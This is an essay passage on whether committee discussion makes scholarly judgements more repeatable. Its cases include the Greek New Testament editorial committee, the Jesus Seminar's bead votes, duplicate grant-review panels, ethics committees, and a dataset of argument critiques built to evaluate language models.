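Philosophers may also write alone because they can get most of the benefits of collaboration without co-authors. They present drafts at seminars, send them to friends and respond to referees, and thank these people in a footnote. In a laboratory, a footnote wouldn't be enough credit for someone who spent six months running an experiment. If this explanation is right, philosophers discuss their work a great deal, but the authorship figures don't measure that discussion.

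The value people place on an individual's own reading or argument is harder to separate from the rest. *Team Philosophy*, a guest post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, observes that philosophers tend to see an idea as coming from one person. The writer doubts that this is entirely true, because other people's comments can have a huge effect on the work. The post also raises the worry that team members can't always follow their own ideas. This matters more when the team needs a view about justice than when it needs a measurement, because a scholar can hardly put her name to a view she does not hold.

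Experimental philosophers run surveys and experiments to study people's intuitions. They often work in ordinary philosophy departments, with the same traditions and much the same promotion rules as their colleagues, but they commonly publish with co-authors. This suggests that co-authorship depends on a field's methods as well as its culture. The comparison is only a rough test, because surveys also take more labour than essays and the field attracts people who like working with psychologists.

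### Dividing the work and agreeing on a reading

Many humanities teams work more like laboratories than seminars. Scholars preparing a large edition of an ancient text have to photograph manuscripts, transcribe them and record every difference. Hugh Houghton, an editor of the Greek New Testament, explains in the Deutsche Bibelgesellschaft's *Interview with Hugh Houghton* that each volume of the *Editio Critica Maior* (ECM), the largest edition now in progress, uses electronic transcriptions of over 150 manuscripts, only 10 to 20 per cent of the total. *The Women Behind Your Critical Editions*, by Paulson and Leggett, introduces staff of the institute in Münster, Germany, that produces the ECM and two shorter editions.

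Two people can transcribe the same page separately, and if they disagree, a third can look at the photograph. Teams that build databases of letters or inscriptions can check most dates and places in a similar way. The members can be strangers and hold opposite views of what the texts mean.

Once the transcriptions are finished, the editors have to choose which wording to print, and they can't settle that by checking a photograph. The same project thus contains both work with a settled method and work without one. A database team makes the same shift when it goes from recording who sent a letter to labelling its tone. Co-authorship figures for the humanities don't separate the two kinds of work, so a rise in joint papers is not evidence that scholars have got better at agreeing on interpretations.

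### The committee on the Greek New Testament

The United Bible Societies, an association of organisations that translate and distribute Bibles, published its first edition of the Greek New Testament in 1966. Translators worldwide use it. A committee chose the text, and its history is a rare record of scholars who had to decide thousands of questions together without a settled method.

The committee improved on an earlier way of combining editors' judgements. In 1898 Eberhard Nestle had produced a Greek text by comparing three printed editions and adopting any reading that two of them shared. The editors did not have to confer. This method cancelled out individual eccentricities, but by the 1940s scholars were complaining that it was mechanical.

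Kurt Aland, a German member of the new committee, described its work in a lecture published in a report by the Hermann Kunst-Stiftung (1985), a foundation supporting the Münster institute. For more than ten years the members met annually for six weeks, usually in the United States, and voted on every decision. The initial members were three Americans, a Scot and Aland. He feared that the majority would rely too mechanically on the rule that the shorter reading is the right one. After heated discussions, one American left and another repeatedly considered resigning.

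Aland nevertheless thought that the lively discussions had taught him things he could not have learned working alone. He was working on Nestle's edition at the same time, and the two texts gradually converged, becoming identical in 1975. A participant's favourable testimony about discussion deserves some weight, but the text under discussion moved towards one that Aland was already preparing, so he had reason to think that the talks had gone well. He also argued against majority decisions for the larger scholarly edition, because he thought they lead to an average text.

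His objection to averages has some merit. If five editors vote separately on each disputed word, the printed text may follow one principle in one verse and the opposite principle in the next, and perhaps no member will be willing to defend the whole text. Unlike a simple vote on each word, discussion can reduce this danger if the members compare their decisions across verses.

Bruce Metzger, an American member, wrote a commentary giving the committee's reasons. In his preface, in Logos' *A Textual Commentary on the Greek New Testament, Second Edition*, he says that members often differed and adopted many readings by majority vote. He worked from a record of the votes and, for most sessions, notes of the discussion. The notes were sometimes incomplete because members had reached a decision without stating reasons that then seemed obvious. Metzger had to supplement or reconstruct those reasons,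 and he circulated his drafts to the other members for correction. Readers assessing the committee's reasoning are therefore sometimes assessing his later reconstruction of it. Aland adds that after the first edition came out, the editors could not always say why they had chosen to list a particular variant.

Members who felt strongly that the majority was wrong could add a signed note to the commentary. A reader commenting on an article by Sung (2020) counted 32 of these notes in the first edition, which discusses about 2,000 places. Metzger signed 25 of them, alone or with a colleague; Allen Wikgren signed 12 and Aland 3. These counts don't show that the committee was nearly unanimous, since members added notes only when they felt strongly. Nor do they show that Metzger disagreed far more than anyone else, since he was writing the book and could easily add a note. Still, readers can see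 from the notes that competent people heard the arguments and remained unconvinced, which a bare majority verdict would have hidden.

Sung also passes on a story that Aland had a second vote, which let him turn a three-to-two defeat into a victory. According to Sung's former teacher, who said he had been the committee's secretary, Aland won this concession in return for agreeing to print the same text in his own edition. The story is second-hand, and the published note on Acts 16:12 counts against it. In that verse, which describes the city of Philippi, the majority adopted a conjecture, and Aland and Metzger objected that it was ill-advised to abandon the manuscripts. The committee had five members, so Aland apparently lost by three votes to two.

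### Grades of certainty

The committee's A to D grades rose between the third edition and the fourth, published in 1993. Kent Clarke's complaint about the grades led to a dispute over whether the two sets can be compared. Petersen (2002), reviewing an essay by Clarke and a co-author, objected that the comparison was meaningless because the committee had redefined the letters.

Clarke replied that the essay had discussed the new definitions, and that they strengthened his case. A B grade, for example, had allowed "some degree of doubt" but now meant almost certain. If the editors had been only as confident as before, many readings should have dropped a grade. Instead, many kept their grade and a very large number rose. Clarke's reply is persuasive. Petersen's objection would have worked if the definitions had become looser, because grades could then have risen without any increase in confidence.

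The rise in grades is hard to attribute to new evidence about the text, because the fourth edition printed the same words as the third. The editors said they had completely reconsidered all the grades, but Clarke thought they had not explained the results adequately. Another possible cause is the change in the committee's membership. Wikgren and the Scottish member, Matthew Black, had left, and two scholars who had not helped to choose the text of the third edition had joined. A committee can become more certain because a frequent dissenter has left, and readers who see only the letter grades will think that the evidence has improved.

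The sixth edition, published in 2026, separated the grades from the decisions altogether. Gurry (2026), in *The Greek New Testament, 6th Revised Edition*, explains that the new committee made no textual decisions. It adopted the text of the ECM for the books the ECM has covered and left the rest as it had been since 1975. The committee then graded these decisions, despite misgivings about the grading system. It gave 269 As, 447 Bs, 235 Cs and 17 Ds, and marked 48 places as undecided. Gurry finds it awkward that readers learn how certain one group is about another group's choices. The arrangement has some merit, though, because people may judge a decision better when they don't have to defend it as their own.

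Houghton, who belongs to the new committee, was surprised that it settled almost everything by consensus, since earlier committees had often voted. One member made a first assessment of each book, a second reviewed it, and the whole committee then heard the arguments on both sides. But the members were mostly deciding which variants to list and what grade to give them. They had agreed early on not to reopen the choice of text, the question over which one of their predecessors had resigned.

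### What another committee would have decided

No one ever gave the same manuscripts to a second committee that had no contact with the first. The closest substitute from the same period is the group of scholars behind the New International Version, an English Bible. They made their own choices between Greek readings, and two editors later reconstructed the Greek text that resulted. According to the introduction to the SBLGNT, another edition of the Greek New Testament, this reconstruction lets readers compare the group's choices with the standard text.

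The two texts differ in a little over 200 places. They agree almost perfectly across the New Testament's roughly 138,000 Greek words, largely because nobody disputes most of those words. If all the differences fell among the 1,440 places that the United Bible Societies' third edition listed as important, the two groups would disagree on about 15 per cent of them. The translators could consult the existing printed editions, and would probably have agreed less often if they had worked from the manuscripts alone.

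For comparison, the editors of the ECM made 33 changes to the text of Mark, 52 to Acts and 80 to Revelation, most of them minor. They had better data than the earlier committee, including computer comparisons of whole manuscripts, and some had trained or worked at the institute that Aland founded. The number of changes therefore reflects both new evidence and new judges, and the editors' shared background may have kept it low.

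One change to the text shows how much could depend on a single member. In some manuscripts of the letter of Jude, the Lord saved a people out of Egypt; in others, Jesus did. Despite strong manuscript support for "Jesus", a majority of three on the old committee rejected it as "difficult to the point of impossibility". Metzger and Wikgren dissented. The ECM editors later chose "Jesus", and the United Bible Societies adopted their text. If one of the three had been somebody else, translators might have had "Jesus" decades earlier. The later decision doesn't prove that the dissenters were right, but it shows that another competent group could agree with them.

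Two editions that agree may also be the work of one committee. The University of Birmingham's *New edition of the Greek New Testament* explains that the board behind the sixth edition is responsible for the next Nestle-Aland edition too. If a verse has the same wording in both books, the match reflects only one board's judgement.

### The Jesus Seminar

In 1985 the American scholar Robert Funk founded the Jesus Seminar to decide which of the sayings attributed to Jesus were really his. Its members read papers in advance, met to discuss them and then voted in secret by dropping coloured beads into a box. *The Five Gospels* (1993) printed the results in four colours. The fifth is the Gospel of Thomas, which is not in the Bible.

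| Colour | Meaning | Points | Average needed, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Jesus undoubtedly said this or something very like it | 3 | Above 0.75 |
| Pink | Jesus probably said something like this | 2 | Above 0.50, up to 0.75 |
| Grey | Jesus did not say this, but the ideas are close to his | 1 | Above 0.25, up to 0.50 |
| Black | Jesus did not say this; it comes from later tradition | 0 | 0.25 or below |

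The average can produce a verdict that few or none of the voters accept. If half choose red and half choose black, the result is exactly 0.50, so the saying appears in grey even though nobody voted for grey. Grey means that Jesus did not say it but might have agreed with it.

A saying could also come out grey when most voters had chosen red or pink. The parable of the two sons in Matthew's Gospel received 58 per cent red or pink votes, yet it appears in grey because enough black votes lowered the average. Suppose that 100 voters cast 18 red, 40 pink, 12 grey and 30 black votes. The saying gets 146 points out of 300, or 0.49, which makes it grey. A majority vote or the median would have made it pink. The organisers acknowledged this effect of black votes and defended it as suitably cautious, since they preferred to leave out a saying when there was enough doubt about it.

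When results are this close, the outcome depends heavily on who votes. If five of the thirty people who voted black had not voted, the saying would have had 146 points out of 285, or 0.51, and the book would have printed it in pink. The New Testament scholar Luke Timothy Johnson and other critics objected that the Seminar was a small, self-selected group whose results did not represent the field. Funk had started the group, scholars with similar interests had joined it, and those who disliked the project mostly stayed away.

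The critics' objection applies to more than a few close votes. The Seminar's members generally rejected the view that Jesus expected the world as people knew it to end soon, so they tended to vote black on sayings that predict the end. They also put the burden of proof on anyone who claimed a saying was authentic. Many other historians, including E. P. Sanders and Dale Allison, consider the expectation of the end central to Jesus's message. A seminar of scholars who agree with them would probably have printed many of the same sayings in pink or red. In that case dozens of votes would have depended on one prior question about what kind of person Jesus was, and counting each vote as a separate finding would exaggerate how much the Seminar had discovered.

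The Seminar's defenders can fairly reply that every committee has a particular membership and starts from premises, and that the Seminar was unusually open about both. It published its rules and reported many of its split votes. Its secret ballot gave junior scholars some protection from pressure to agree with Funk, while the Bible committee's small meetings could not give its members similar protection. However, the published votes came after the discussions, so nobody can tell from them whether discussion changed anyone's mind.

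The Bible committee's choices look more repeatable than the Seminar's, although no one has compared the two under the same conditions. Textual critics argue over a limited set of readings in manuscripts that everyone can inspect. The Seminar had to work back from written gospels to speech that nobody wrote down at the time, and its members could not avoid using a picture of Jesus to guide them.

### Disagreement as a result of inquiry

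Many humanities scholars would object to judging committees by whether they agree, because they think a lasting disagreement about a text can itself be a finding.

In Henry James's *The Turn of the Screw*, a governess becomes convinced that ghosts are haunting the children in her care. In 1934 the critic Edmund Wilson argued that she is hallucinating. His opponents pointed out that she describes a dead man she has never met, and the housekeeper recognises him from the description. Wilson's defenders now have to explain that scene, while critics who believe in the ghosts have to explain why nobody else clearly admits to seeing them. Critics still disagree, but they know much more about what each reading requires, and many have concluded that the story supports both. If a panel reported only that it had voted four to one for hallucination, it would leave out what critics have learned about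 both readings.

In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie argued more generally that some concepts, such as art and democracy, are essentially contested. People agree on some admired examples but give different weight to the qualities that make them admirable, and each side can support its view with respectable arguments. Gallie thought this competition could improve how everyone uses the concept, because rivals keep drawing attention to qualities that the others neglect. If he was right, a committee that settled the meaning of democracy would end a useful argument without discovering anything.

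Disagreement can also be useful when a question does have one right answer. Philosophers of science study how communities divide intellectual work, a subject covered in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge*. If every researcher pursues the theory that currently looks best, nobody will develop the others far enough to find out whether they are better. A field may therefore benefit if some members keep working on an unpopular view. The same reasoning favours publishing minority notes, such as Metzger and Wikgren's objection in Jude, which later editors could still consider.

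Even so, somebody must be wrong in a dispute like the one over Mark's angry Jesus, and a disagreement can last for poor reasons, such as loyalty to a teacher or a school. The best sign that a disagreement is fruitful is that the arguments change. The discussion has achieved something, even without a verdict, if both sides have given up claims they once made and can state the strongest objection to their own view. Continued disagreement does not reflect well on the field if both sides are repeating what their teachers said.

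Some groups nevertheless have to choose. The ECM's editors left 371 places undecided across Mark, Acts, Revelation and the shorter letters from James to Jude, and printed two readings at each, one above the other. A translator still has to choose one. The sixth edition made for translators marks fewer than 50 of these places with a diamond and prints only the upper reading, which is usually the one in the previous edition.

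## Grant, research-assessment and ethics panels

Investigators occasionally convene a second panel to judge copies of the same grant proposals, whereas the committee on the Greek New Testament never had a rival working from the same manuscripts. Most of the panels they have studied consist of scientists, but they too have no agreed way to measure a proposal's merit.

### Two panels and the same 65 proposals

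In an experiment published in 2012, Fogelholm and colleagues randomly divided thirty reviewers between two panels. Both panels judged the same 65 proposals in clinical medicine and epidemiology submitted to the Academy of Finland. In each panel, two reviewers separately scored each proposal on a six-point scale, and the panel then discussed it and gave it a score.

Before discussion, the two reviewers' scores differed by at least two points on 40 per cent of proposals in one panel and 36 per cent in the other. After discussion, the two panels' scores differed by that much on 26 per cent of proposals. The panels would have agreed more closely if each had simply averaged its reviewers' two private scores. Those averages differed by at least two points on only 14 per cent of proposals.

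That comparison is slightly biased against discussion. Averages of two scores tend to fall near the middle of the scale, so large gaps between them are rarer even if the panels agree no better about which proposals are good. Cohen's kappa, which allows for this, was 0.23 both with and without discussion. The 95 per cent confidence intervals were wide, at 0.08 to 0.39 for the discussed scores and 0.00 to 0.46 for the averages. There was no sign that discussion made the verdicts more repeatable, but the experiment could have missed a modest benefit or harm.

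*What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?* (Guthrie, Ghiga and Wooding, 2018) reviewed 105 papers and found conflicting evidence about consistency. It reports 65 to 69 per cent agreement between the two Finnish panels, and 83 per cent in a later study of two independent panels. Two older studies had found 73 and 75 per cent. Much of this agreement could be due to chance, since two panels that each picked a fifth of the proposals at random would agree on 68 per cent of them.

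### Four panels modelled on the NIH

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, keeps its panel meetings confidential. Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017), in *'Your comments are meaner than your score'*, therefore set up four panels themselves. They recruited 42 experienced reviewers, had a retired NIH officer run the meetings, and filmed the discussions. Three panels met in a hotel near Chicago and one met by video. The panels drew on 25 real cancer research applications, with the applicants' names changed, though not every panel received every application.

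The panels followed the NIH's procedure. Three assigned reviewers read each application and scored it privately from 1 (best) to 9. Each panel then discussed only the half of its applications with the best average scores. For each of these, the assigned reviewers announced their scores, the panel discussed the application, and the assigned reviewers announced their final scores. The other members then scored the application, normally within the range of those final scores. The panel's overall score was the average of everyone's scores, multiplied by ten.

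Pier and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa that works with more than two judges and has the same scale. Negative values mean that judges agree less than would be expected by chance.

| Scores | Agreement within panels | Agreement between panels |
|---|---|---|
| Private scores, all applications | 0.090 | 0.231 |
| Private scores, discussed applications only | −0.224 | −0.012 |
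| Assigned reviewers' scores after discussion | 0.553 | 0.095 |
| Whole panel's scores after discussion | 0.665 | −0.052 |

Before discussion, agreement was higher between panels than within them, because the between-panel figure compares scores averaged over three reviewers. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts almost exactly this rise, from 0.090 to 0.229. After discussion, members of the same panel agreed fairly well, but different panels agreed no better than chance.

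In Pier and colleagues' study, discussion did not create agreement between panels, and there is little reason to think that it destroyed any. For the applications that the panels discussed, between-panel agreement was about zero both before and after the meeting. Pier and colleagues, who had expected discussion to bring the panels closer together, emphasise that agreement fell from 0.231 to −0.052, but the first figure covers all the applications and the second covers only those discussed.

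The 12 applications that at least two panels discussed provide better evidence of harm. The gap between the highest and lowest panel averages grew from 0.7 points to 1.3 after discussion, an increase that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Even this may exaggerate the effect of discussion. A panel discussed an application only if its members had privately scored it well, so those scores started close together and had room to spread out.

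The four panels gave very different scores to one application, which the investigators called Abel. Its average private scores were 2.0, 2.7, 3.3 and 3.7. After discussion, the first panel gave it 20, the second 29 and the third 50. The fourth did not discuss it. On the NIH's scale, 20 means outstanding and 50 means good, so the same application could have been near the top of one panel's list and too low on another's to be considered for funding.

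### Agreeing on what a number means

Some of the talk in these meetings was about the scores more than the science. Pier and colleagues counted 56 occasions when reviewers justified their own scores and 15 when somebody challenged another person's. In one meeting, all three reviewers of an application announced a final score of 4. The chair said that the concerns they had raised were serious and that 4 was a very high score. One reviewer moved to 5, and the other two immediately did the same.

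Panels with more challenges also changed scores more often, whereas reviewers' explanations of their own scores made little difference. With only four panels, this correlation can't show that the challenges caused the changes. But it suggests how panels could come to apply different standards, since each works out for itself what deserves a 4 without telling the others.

Differences in severity between panels can't explain the disagreement about Abel. The first panel was harsher, with final scores averaging 38 compared with about 32 in each of the others, yet it gave Abel its best score. Funders therefore wouldn't fully resolve such disagreements by comparing applications only with others that the same panel had scored.

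A much larger study suggests that correcting for severity would generally help little. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) covers 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. Adjusting every score for how lenient or strict its reviewer usually was would have reduced disagreement by only about 1.5 per cent. Most of the disagreement was specific to the pairing of reviewer and application. A calibration session may get reviewers to use the scale in the same way, but they will still disagree about which applications are good.

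The NIH experiment also tested panels on an unusually hard set of applications. All of them had eventually won funding, 16 at the first attempt and nine after revision. Pier (2018), a companion paper, reports that reviewers could not tell these two groups apart. The intraclass correlation and similar measures of agreement fall when the cases are similar, because there are fewer real differences for the judges to agree about. The same reviewers would probably have agreed more on a pool that included very weak applications. But funders with little money do have to choose between good applications like these.

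### What changes in an ordinary meeting

Most studies have only one panel per proposal and compare its scores before and after the meeting. *A retrospective analysis of the effect of discussion* (Carpenter, Sullivan and colleagues, 2015) did this for panels run by the American Institute of Biological Sciences. Discussion changed scores only slightly on average, but moved at least 10 per cent of applications across a possible funding line. When scores changed, they often got worse. Longer discussions did not produce noticeably larger changes.

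The changes were somewhat smaller in panels that met by telephone, perhaps because reviewers were less engaged. However, *Peer review of health research funding proposals* (2018), a systematic review, notes that panels met face to face in 2009 and 2010 and by telephone in 2011 and 2012. Other differences between those years could have contributed.

Carpenter and colleagues had no second panel and no answer key, so their figures can't show how many of the changed verdicts were corrections.

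The tendency for scores to get worse may arise because panels can point out a flaw, such as a missing control group, more easily than they can prove originality, much as players in the card game could reject a rule more easily than establish one. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise* (2016), pairs of reviewers agreed about whether an application deserved funding for 81 to 82 per cent of the weaker applications but only 33 to 35 per cent of the best. More expert pairs agreed no more often. The contrast is partly due to the scale. Only a narrow band of scores counted as fundable, so two reviewers who both admired an application could disagree about whether it was fundable even when their scores differed only slightly.

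Obrecht and colleagues (2007) studied what committee discussion added to the review of research awards. Later researchers group their finding with Fogelholm's. Discussion reduced disagreement among members but did not make the final score more reliable overall.

### Why the Marie Curie panels look so consistent

The largest European study appears at first to contradict all this. Pina, Hren and Marušić (2015), in *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, analysed 24,897 proposals to an EU programme that funds researchers' training and mobility. Three raters scored each proposal from 0 to 100 at home, then met in Brussels and agreed on a consensus score.

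The consensus score correlated at 0.957 with the average of the three private scores. The two differed by less than two points for 61 per cent of proposals and by ten or more for 1.5 per cent. These larger changes raised scores about as often as they lowered them. Pina and colleagues also found that a typical rater's score was about five points from the proposal's average, and concluded that agreement was generally high.

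The 0.957 compares three people's scores before they meet with the same three people's scores afterwards, so it does not measure agreement between judges in the way the Finnish and American experiments do. Three raters with an eccentric view of a proposal could average 60, meet, and agree on 60. Scores that stay the same like this give a perfect correlation, even if three other raters would have settled on 85.

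The five-point figure does compare different people, but it doesn't show how well they distinguished good proposals from bad. Most Marie Curie proposals scored close to the overall mean of 80, so raters' scores could hardly differ by much. Reviewers' scores at Foundation Dam, one of the Norwegian funders, differed by less than those at the other three funders, but they were the least reliable because the reviewers gave nearly all applications similar marks.

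The intraclass correlation, which was 0.67 for the private scores, is the best guide to what a second trio would have said. It almost certainly describes the average of three raters. Pina and colleagues give the correlations between different raters' scores on each criterion, and if the criteria count equally, these imply that two raters' overall scores correlate at about 0.39. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average of three such raters would have a reliability of about 0.66. A single Marie Curie rater was therefore more reliable than a single NIH reviewer in Pier's experiment, but still far from consistent.

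The three studies are therefore compatible. The Marie Curie meetings mostly confirmed the raters' existing average, so they could hardly have made it more repeatable. In Finland, too, the discussed scores were no more repeatable than the averages. The higher reliability of the Marie Curie scores preceded the meetings, and the wider range of proposals may account for much of it.

Raters also marked criteria such as scientific merit, training and impact separately, but they seem to have formed an overall opinion and chosen marks to match. One rater's marks for different criteria correlated at 0.56 to 0.74, while different raters' marks for the same criterion correlated at only 0.29 to 0.37. This weakens Grofman's case for voting separately on the parts of a question, which depends on judges assessing each part independently.

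### Are the humanities harder to judge?

Reviewers of Australian grant proposals agreed no better in the sciences than in the social sciences and humanities. If a settled method in a field made its proposals easier to judge, reviewers in the sciences should have agreed much better. Jayasinghe, Marsh and Bond (2003) analysed over 10,000 ratings of proposals by individual assessors for the Australian Research Council. The reliability of a single assessor's overall rating was 0.19 in the sciences and 0.21 in the social sciences and humanities. Proposals in both groups had slightly more than four assessors on average, which gives an average rating with a reliability of just over 0.5.

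So the humanities and social sciences were not harder to judge consistently, but both figures are very low. Even a field with a settled method for checking results has none for judging proposals. A chemist can check whether a reaction works, but she has no comparable test of whether a proposed reaction is worth three years of funding.

Hesselberg and colleagues cite an Austrian analysis of about 23,000 ratings that found higher reliability in the humanities than in the biological sciences. They predicted that their own data would show the least disagreement in the humanities and social sciences, but found the most in the humanities. The difference between the humanities and the natural sciences was only 0.07 of a point on a seven-point scale. Nearly all of it came from one funder, so it may reflect how that funder runs its humanities panels.

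The Marie Curie raters also disagreed more in economics, the social sciences and the humanities, which the programme grouped together. All three raters were at least ten points apart on 12.8 per cent of these proposals, compared with 8.3 per cent overall. But final scores in this group were also more spread out than in most others. Raters can disagree by more without being less reliable if the proposals also differ more from one another. This may be why the Australian and Austrian studies, which measured reliability, give a different impression from the European and Norwegian ones, which measured the size of disagreements.

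Even the consistency the Australian assessors achieved may not have come entirely from the merit of the proposals. Jayasinghe, Marsh and Bond found that proposals from more prestigious universities received higher ratings. In the social sciences and humanities, an Australian university's status influenced Australian assessors more than it influenced overseas assessors. Assessors who respect the same universities will agree with each other more, whether or not those universities submit better proposals.

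### How panels make their own rules

Scores can't show how panel members handle their disagreements. The sociologist Michèle Lamont studied this for *How Professors Think* (2009) by interviewing members of American panels that award grants and fellowships in the humanities and social sciences, and by sitting in on three of the panels.

Lamont found that panellists from different disciplines had different ideas of quality. Historians largely agreed about what good historical work looks like. Scholars of English literature were divided, and some doubted that quality was a property of the work at all. Philosophers tended to think that only philosophers could judge philosophy, and other panellists found philosophy proposals hard to deal with.

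The panels nevertheless reached decisions, because their members followed unwritten rules. They tried to judge each proposal by the standards of its own discipline, and deferred to whichever member knew its field best. They expected one another to set aside personal tastes and friendships. Following these rules let members regard the result as fair even when they had lost an argument. Members also traded support for the proposals each favoured.

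Deference to the specialist is sensible when one member knows more, but it can leave a panel of six with only one independent judgement of the philosophy proposal. The verdict then depends on which philosopher the funder invited, as in the model in which voters follow an opinion leader. Lamont's account helps explain how a panel could work conscientiously, agree and still reach a different verdict from another panel.

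For *‘Are you siding with a personality or the grant proposal?’* (2017), Coveney, Herbert and colleagues interviewed members of two Australian grant panels, one in basic science and one in public health. Several suggested that one person could decide a grant's fate with a well-made sentence. Some complained that strict conflict-of-interest rules often sent the only real expert out of the room. The panels also judged good science differently: the basic scientists looked for novelty, while the public health panel was readier to support solid, practical work that would improve health. A proposal on the border between the two fields might therefore do well or badly depending on which panel received it.

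British panels had to invent more of their rules in 2014, when the Research Excellence Framework, the national assessment of university research, first graded "impact". Impact meant the benefit that research had brought outside academia, and it counted for a fifth of each department's result. Panels of academics and outside users of research graded written case studies submitted by universities. For *The Evaluators' Eye* (2018), Gemma Derrick interviewed evaluators from the health and life sciences before and after the exercise.

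Evaluators began with varied ideas about what impact was and how to value it. They had official definitions but no past decisions to compare cases with. They developed working rules and shortcuts in their meetings and came to apply a common approach. Derrick therefore treats the panel's understanding of impact as largely a product of the group.

Making shared rules was a reasonable way for the panel to apply a new criterion, since without them it would probably have treated similar departments differently. But consensus at the end of the exercise shows only that the members had learned to apply their own rules. A second panel with the same official guidance might have made other rules and applied them just as consistently. Nobody convened one, so it is unknown how much the judgements depended on the rules this panel made.

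### One study before many ethics committees

Research ethics committees decide whether a study treats its participants acceptably. A researcher working at several hospitals may have to apply to a separate committee at each, creating an accidental experiment in which many groups judge the same case.

Green and colleagues (2006) described the ethics review of one observational study of primary care at 43 sites belonging to the American Department of Veterans Affairs. The study qualified for a quick review under federal rules, but only ten committees gave it one. Another 31 insisted on a full review, one exempted the study from review, and one rejected it as too risky. Two committees picked at random would have treated it the same way only about 56 per cent of the time, although they were applying the same regulations.

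Forty-two of the 43 sites agreed that the study could go ahead. But one study that nearly everyone finds acceptable can't show whether committees can tell acceptable studies from unacceptable ones. Testing that would require many applications of varying quality. England's Health Research Authority has also sent the same application to several committees, in an exercise called Shared Ethical Debate, to compare their reasoning and make it more consistent.

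Some ethicists defend a degree of inconsistency. Edwards, Ashcroft and Kirchin argued in 2004 that committees may reasonably reach different moral judgements about the same study. One might give more weight to a small risk and another to the value of the knowledge, without either making a mistake. This defence works better for hard cases than for the 43 committees' decisions. Whether a study qualifies for a quick review is mostly a question of applying a rule, and the committee that granted an exemption seems to have got it wrong.

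These comparisons also reveal little about discussion, because they do not include the members' private opinions from before the meetings.

### The case for disagreement

Some defenders of peer review deny that low agreement among reviewers is a fault. In *Disagreements in peer review*, Hill starts from the work of the philosopher Carole Lee. Reviewers may come from different specialisms and notice different things, and they may interpret a criterion such as novelty in different but equally reasonable ways. Hill points out that there would be little reason to ask more than one reviewer if they could be expected to agree.

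The argument is right about individual reviewers. Suppose three people review a proposal to study hospital records. A statistician scores it 3 because the analysis is weak, a doctor scores it 8 because the question matters to patients, and a privacy lawyer scores it 4. Their disagreement contains more information than three identical scores would.

Different expertise justifies disagreement within a panel, but it doesn't follow that panels should disagree with each other. If every panel has one specialist of each kind, and specialists of the same kind see the same strengths and flaws, every panel will reach the same average score. But if the funder picks reviewers without regard to specialism, one panel may consist of three statisticians who each give a proposal 3, and another of three doctors who each give it 8. Funders therefore have a reason to put the same mixture of expertise on every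 panel.

Lee accepts that low agreement can make outcomes depend arbitrarily on whose perspectives the panel includes. Hesselberg and colleagues go further. They accept that some disagreement is useful, but compare a panel to a thermometer. If two readings taken moments apart differ by three degrees, nobody can rely on the thermometer, however good the explanation for the difference.

The evidence on whether disagreements come from expertise is mixed. Guthrie and colleagues report one study in which reviewers with backgrounds in research, practice and policy had an intraclass correlation of only 0.12, and reviewers from different disciplines agreed less than those from the same one. Both findings are what we would expect if disagreements come from expertise. In Norway, reviewers chosen for their knowledge of the subject disagreed about 15 per cent more than other reviewers, although Hesselberg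 and colleagues had expected them to agree more. Experts may see real problems that others miss and disagree about them, but funders may also send experts the most complicated proposals. Over half of the variation in disagreement was not attributable to any particular funder, programme, application or reviewer. Some of it may be legitimate difference of opinion and some may be chance, but we cannot tell which from the scores.

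Hill concludes that panels should talk more, because averaging scores early discards the reasons behind them and reviewers need time to work through their differences. The experiments with duplicate panels don't support the hope that more discussion will make scores more repeatable. It might still give applicants better criticism or lead panels to drop more bad arguments, but neither Fogelholm nor Pier measured these effects.

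### What reviewers think of the discussion

Reviewers mostly think well of panel meetings. *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion* (Gallo, Schmaling and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey of 671 scientists who had recently served on a panel. Of these, 88 per cent thought the discussions had been fair and balanced, and 70 per cent found them useful for clarifying differences of opinion. Most also believed discussion had affected the outcome and helped the panel choose the best science.

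Their written comments were less favourable. Some said that members who had not read a proposal voted with the reviewer they liked more. Others said that panels accepted the primary reviewer's opinion and were reluctant to explore a dissenting one. People with complaints were probably more likely to write a comment. But only 9.4 per cent of the scientists whom Gallo and colleagues contacted responded, and those who dislike panels may have been less willing to answer a survey about them.

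Reviewers can tell whether everyone had a chance to speak, whether the chair kept order, and whether they understood a proposal better by the end. They don't see another panel judge the same proposals, so they cannot tell whether it would have chosen differently. In the NIH experiment, members of all four panels saw their colleagues' scores move closer together, and any of them could reasonably have felt that the process had worked.

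Guthrie and colleagues conclude that panel judgements are at best a weak predictor of how funded research performs, though researchers usually measure performance by publications and citations, which are imperfect indicators. Panels may be better at removing bad proposals than at ranking good ones. Guthrie and colleagues cite researchers who think reviewers can usually identify the top 20 to 30 per cent of proposals, but can't pick out the top 10 per cent.

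Funders could therefore reserve discussion for proposals on which raters disagree. Pina and colleagues suggest averaging the private scores for most Marie Curie proposals and holding meetings only for the roughly 15 per cent on which raters clearly differ. Guthrie and colleagues suggest that funders consider a lottery for part of the process. If two panels would rank the good proposals differently, a lottery among them makes the role of chance explicit and saves the cost of the meeting. It would also let funders assess how much meetings improve selection, by comparing projects picked by a panel with those picked by lottery.

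## Experts who rated philosophical arguments before and after discussion

The experiments with duplicate grant panels compared scores for whole proposals, so they could not show whether discussion changed how people judged a particular argument. Cooper and colleagues collected figures on this by having four to six people score the same objections to philosophical and political claims, first alone and then again after hours of discussion. They did this to check a larger dataset, which they built to measure how well language models judge arguments.

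### Why they rated arguments

Nobody can mark an opinion about free will right or wrong, so Cooper and colleagues ask raters how much a critique damages a position, meaning a text that makes or defends a claim. The team took positions from sources including books, blogs, students' coursework and competitive debates. Language models wrote about half of the 951 critiques in the version that describes the test.

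The team expects people to agree more about critiques than about conclusions. Raters can check an objection against the stated position to see whether it is relevant, and they can judge one quality of a critique at a time. The team concedes that this expectation is hard to justify in theory, and points to the example of philosophy. Philosophers have settled few of their large debates, but both sides often agree on which arguments matter, and textbooks mostly teach arguments.

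One position in the dataset is an attempt to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises, which many philosophers think impossible. The premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and that everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true. The conclusion is that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

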